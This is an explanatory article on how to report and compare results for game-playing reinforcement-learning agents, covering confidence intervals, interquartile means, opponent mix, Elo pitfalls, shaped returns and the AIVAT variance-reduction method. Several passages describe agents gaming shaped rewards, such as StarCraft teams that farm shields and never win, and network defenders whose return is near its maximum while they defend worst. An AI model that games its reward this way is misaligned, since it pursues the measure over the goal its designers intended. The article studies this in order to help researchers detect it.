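A "±" in a results table can show either a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while the interval describes the uncertainty of their average. For the four Generals.io pairs, the standard deviation would be ±110 and the interval ±175. With 100 pairs, they might be ±110 and ±22. The paper recommends the interval for comparing methods, but computes it with the 1.96 multiplier, which is too small for a handful of runs.

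### What researchers should report across runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how unreliable results from a few runs can be. They took 100 runs of each of several published methods and repeatedly drew random samples of the size used in the original publication, between 5 and 20 runs. The median scores varied so much between samples that some published figures were far above or below the method's expected score. Considerable uncertainty remained even with 50 runs.

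Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and the size of the improvement, not just whether a result passes a significance test. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to one odd run than the mean and less noisy than the median.

The interquartile mean can hide training runs in which a shaped reward goes wrong. Suppose eight of ten runs produce teams that win 95% of their battles, and the other two produce teams that learn to farm shields and never win. The mean win rate is 76%, but the interquartile mean is 95% because it drops the two failures. Those two runs matter most when measuring how often a reward goes wrong. Listing every run's result takes one line and avoids the problem.

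Newer guidance is more cautious about using intervals to make up for a small number of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which four kinds of 95% interval, computed from ten runs of a standard learning method on a small navigation task, missed the average found from 250 samples. An interval that makes fewer assumptions did contain it, but such intervals are so wide, even with many runs, that they may be useless. One example can't establish how often ordinary intervals fail, but it is a reason not to treat their endpoints as exact when there are only ten runs.

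Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers on cooperating agents, many of them tested in SMAC's small StarCraft battles. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs, 32 test games every 10,000 time steps, 95% confidence intervals, and reporting both the return and a game-specific measure such as win rate.

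It also calls for 320 new games with the best version of the agents found during training. Training for 2 million steps gives 200 tests of 32 games each. If a team's true win rate stayed at 50% throughout, its best test would still show about 74%, because it would be the luckiest of 200. The new games remove this bias because they weren't used to choose the version.

The protocol's summary across tasks can mislead when rewards are shaped, because it uses the return, scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the map where MA-Trace learned to farm shields, a team that farms would score higher than one that wins, and only the separate win rates would show which team wins more.

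The choice of maps can also change a result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which has five runs per method. Across all 14 maps combined, QMIX did better than VDN, an earlier method for training teams. On six of the maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, the difference disappeared and VDN even seemed to learn faster. Researchers who choose their maps after seeing the results can therefore favour a method without altering any data.

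### Weak opponents, mixed opponents and timeouts

Win rate stays near 50% in self-play and levels off near 100% against a weak opponent. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates were at or close to 100% on most of the popular SMAC maps.

Games against an opponent of similar strength are much more informative than games against one that almost always loses or almost always wins. For example, if one agent beats a weak program 98% of the time and another beats it 99% of the time, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 games per agent. The same difference is a gap of 122 points on the Elo scale, so if the scale holds, the better agent should win 67% of games between the two. Around 70 of those games would be enough to show that it is better.

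An average over many opponents depends on how often the agent meets each of them. The superhuman Generals.io agent won 82.5% of its rated games on the public ladder, but its record against human players varied with their ratings:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or above | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

A different mix of opponents would have changed the overall figure even if the agent had stayed the same. The mix can even reverse a comparison between two agents. If Agent A wins 70% of its games against strong players and 90% against weak ones, while Agent B wins 65% and 85%, A is better against both groups. But if 80% of A's opponents are strong and only 20% of B's are, A wins 74% overall and B wins 81%.

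The rule for timeouts can also reverse a ranking, since counting them as defeats favours a bold agent and counting them as half a win favours a cautious one. The turn limit matters too. Straka, Lisý and Schmid stop training games after 2,048 turns, but their tournament between shaped and unshaped agents had a limit of 1,024, so an agent that would have won on turn 1,500 got only a draw.

### What Elo adds, and where it fails

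Elo ratings take the strength of each opponent into account, which solves the problem of A and B above. After each game, the usual method updates a player's rating by

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. With K = 20, the winner of a game between equals gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. Beating a much weaker player gains almost nothing, because the expected score was already close to 1.

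The constant K controls how quickly old games stop mattering, and it can change how certain a lead looks. Straka, Lisý and Schmid recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the agent's two months on the ladder. The agent came first every time, by 154 points for K = 10, 137 for K = 20 and 156 for K = 40. They then randomly redrew the days of play many times and recalculated the ratings. Another player matched or passed the agent in 0.3% of these redraws for K = 10, but in 6% for K = 20 and 25% for K = 40. With K = 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, so a player on a good streak can briefly reach the top.

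Ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote programs for 12 games from a university contest, each with its own pool of human-written opponents. The programs written with Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in one game with a rating of 1010 and fifteenth in another with 2224. Yang and colleagues sensibly avoid averaging ratings across games. Within each game, they keep the opponents and their ratings fixed, so a higher rating later in a run can't come from a change in the pool. They repeat each experiment three times and report the median.

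Elo gives each player a single number, which can't describe players who beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three average 50%, so Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts an even game for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. Now add an exact copy of B to the pool. A's average rises to 57% because it has two opponents it usually beats, and C's falls to 43%. A now has the highest rating, although no player has changed. Pools of agents from one self-play run are especially likely to contain near copies. Unlike a ranking, a full table of who beats whom shows these circles.

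### When shaped return is the better instrument

A win or loss gives at most one bit of information per game, and almost none when the result is nearly certain. Shaped return usually varies from game to game even if the agent always wins or always loses, so it can show progress in NetHack long before the first ascension and distinguish two agents that both beat a weak opponent almost every time.

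The benefit is easiest to calculate for a score that decides the game, such as the final margin in Go. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve with the same spread for both agents. The number of games needed for 80% power is then:

| True win rates | Games per agent, counting wins | Games per agent, averaging margins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 990 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 410 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,320 | 210 |

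Margins are a little more efficient than win rate between evenly matched players and about eleven times as efficient when the agent nearly always wins. This efficiency is the best argument for measuring by return, and a strong one for a researcher who can run only a few hundred games.

Most shaped returns won't do this well. Points in DouDizhu can double several times in one game, so a few games with large scores can dominate an average. A reward for gathering resources also varies for reasons unrelated to who wins. More seriously, if the return ranks the wrong agent higher, as in the chess example, a smaller margin of error only makes a researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

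### AIVAT: less noise without bias

Poker researchers have found a way to use intermediate information to reduce noise without changing what they measure. They needed one because chance can obscure even large differences in skill. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that professionals consider this a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

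AIVAT corrects each result for luck, using a rough estimate of how many chips each situation is worth. Suppose a player is equally likely to be dealt a strong card, worth an estimated +6 chips, or a weak one, worth −4. The average is +1, so AIVAT subtracts 5 from the result of the hand if the strong card comes and adds 5 if the weak one does. A player who wins 8 chips with the strong card and loses 4 with the weak one then has corrected results of 3 and 1. The average is still 2, but the gap between the results falls from 12 chips to 2.

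In general, the correction for each random event is

(average estimated value before the event) − (estimated value after the event).

The correction averages zero by construction, even if the estimates are poor. Bad estimates remove less noise, or may add some, but over many hands they can't favour either player. Burch and colleagues prove this and point out that players therefore can't improve their expected score by playing to suit the estimates.

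An earlier method, MIVAT, corrected for luck in the cards dealt. AIVAT also corrects for the agent's own random choices, which is possible because researchers know the probability with which a program bets, calls or folds. And it averages over the hidden cards the agent might have held, weighting each hand by how likely the agent was to take the same actions with it. The opponent can't see those cards, so it would have acted the same way whichever hand the agent held.

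Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of one program. The last column shows how many hands would give a 95% margin of ±5 big blinds per 100 hands:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 chips | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | 99,000 |
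| AIVAT | 8.10 | 25,000 |

AIVAT cuts the standard deviation by more than two thirds, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. The table also explains the Claudico result. If hands in that match varied as much as in this test, 80,000 of them would give a margin of about ±9 big blinds per 100 hands, almost exactly the size of the loss. With AIVAT, the margin would have been under ±3.

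The gain depends on how good the estimates are. In a tiny version of poker, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy behind the estimates. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, it removed 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategies the researchers knew. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the same technique was even more effective with DeepStack, a stronger poker program. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) reports that researchers have also used AIVAT methods in evaluating the poker program Pluribus and in several annual computer poker competitions.

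AIVAT and a shaped return both add intermediate terms to the result, but a player can't gain by steering the game towards situations to which AIVAT assigns high values, because the corrections average to zero for every strategy, much as potential-based payments cancel in every game. The proof also holds for results that aren't measured in chips. If the estimate is the chance of winning and the result is 1 or 0, AIVAT gives a less noisy win rate. It requires known probabilities for the random events, and it doesn't correct for luck in training.

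### Comparing agents trained on different rewards

Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, even when both look like scores between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* describes a language model trained on three different rewards. At the start of training, all three versions of the model gave exact answers between 4.5% and 4.8% of the time, but their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113.

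The study scored all the versions on the same separate questions. Training on exact answers alone matched the measure exactly but gave the worst result, an average of 27.1% exact answers against 30.5% and 30.7% for the rewards with partial credit. It came last with all three seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 27. That is fairly good evidence for three seeds, but it holds only if every run stops at the same early point. When the runs continued to their full length, the exact-answer reward came last with two of the three seeds.

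Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, apply the same principle to agents that defend a simulated computer network. They trained agents on five rewards, with 25 runs for each setting, and tested every agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Whatever the training reward, they judged each agent by the average number of machines under the attacker's control at each step. These are the results when the attacker moves first, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines:

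| Reward at each step | Average return | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 if all are compromised | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | −492.9 | 4.1 |
| The same, with costs for defensive actions | −657.8 | 5.7 |

The agents in the third row have a return close to zero, the highest their reward allows. They are still the worst defenders in the table, because their reward does not penalise an attack until the attacker controls every machine. The agents in the top two rows defend equally well, but their returns differ by 20.

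Returns can mislead even under a single reward. With the reward in the top row, agents that moved before the attacker had a lower return (93.5) but only 0.3 compromised machines. The reward depends on the network's state at the end of each step, so an agent that moves second can repair a machine just before then and earn the point, even though the attacker controlled the machine for part of the step and the common measure counts it as compromised.

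A measure applied to all the agents can still leave out something that matters to the operator. In a second, more realistic simulator, the agents that Bates and colleagues trained on a simple positive reward scored slightly better than those trained on the simulator's standard reward, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41. But the attacker disrupted the network's most important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. The score counts every machine equally, so an operator who cares mainly about that server might reasonably prefer the agents with the worse score.

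### A reporting checklist

A published comparison of game-playing agents should state:

- the win rate and the shaped return, both from the same test games, with the reward formula and the discount factor
- the number of wins, draws, losses and timeouts, the time limit, and how the win rate counts draws and timeouts
- the opponents, how often each agent met them, and a table of who beat whom if there are more than two agents
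- the number of games, and whether the agents replayed the same deals or maps with the seats swapped
- the number of training runs, the result of each, and whether a "±" is a standard deviation or a confidence interval
- how the researchers chose the final version of each agent, with its results from games they did not use for the choice
- for agents trained on different rewards, one measure that does not depend on any of those rewards
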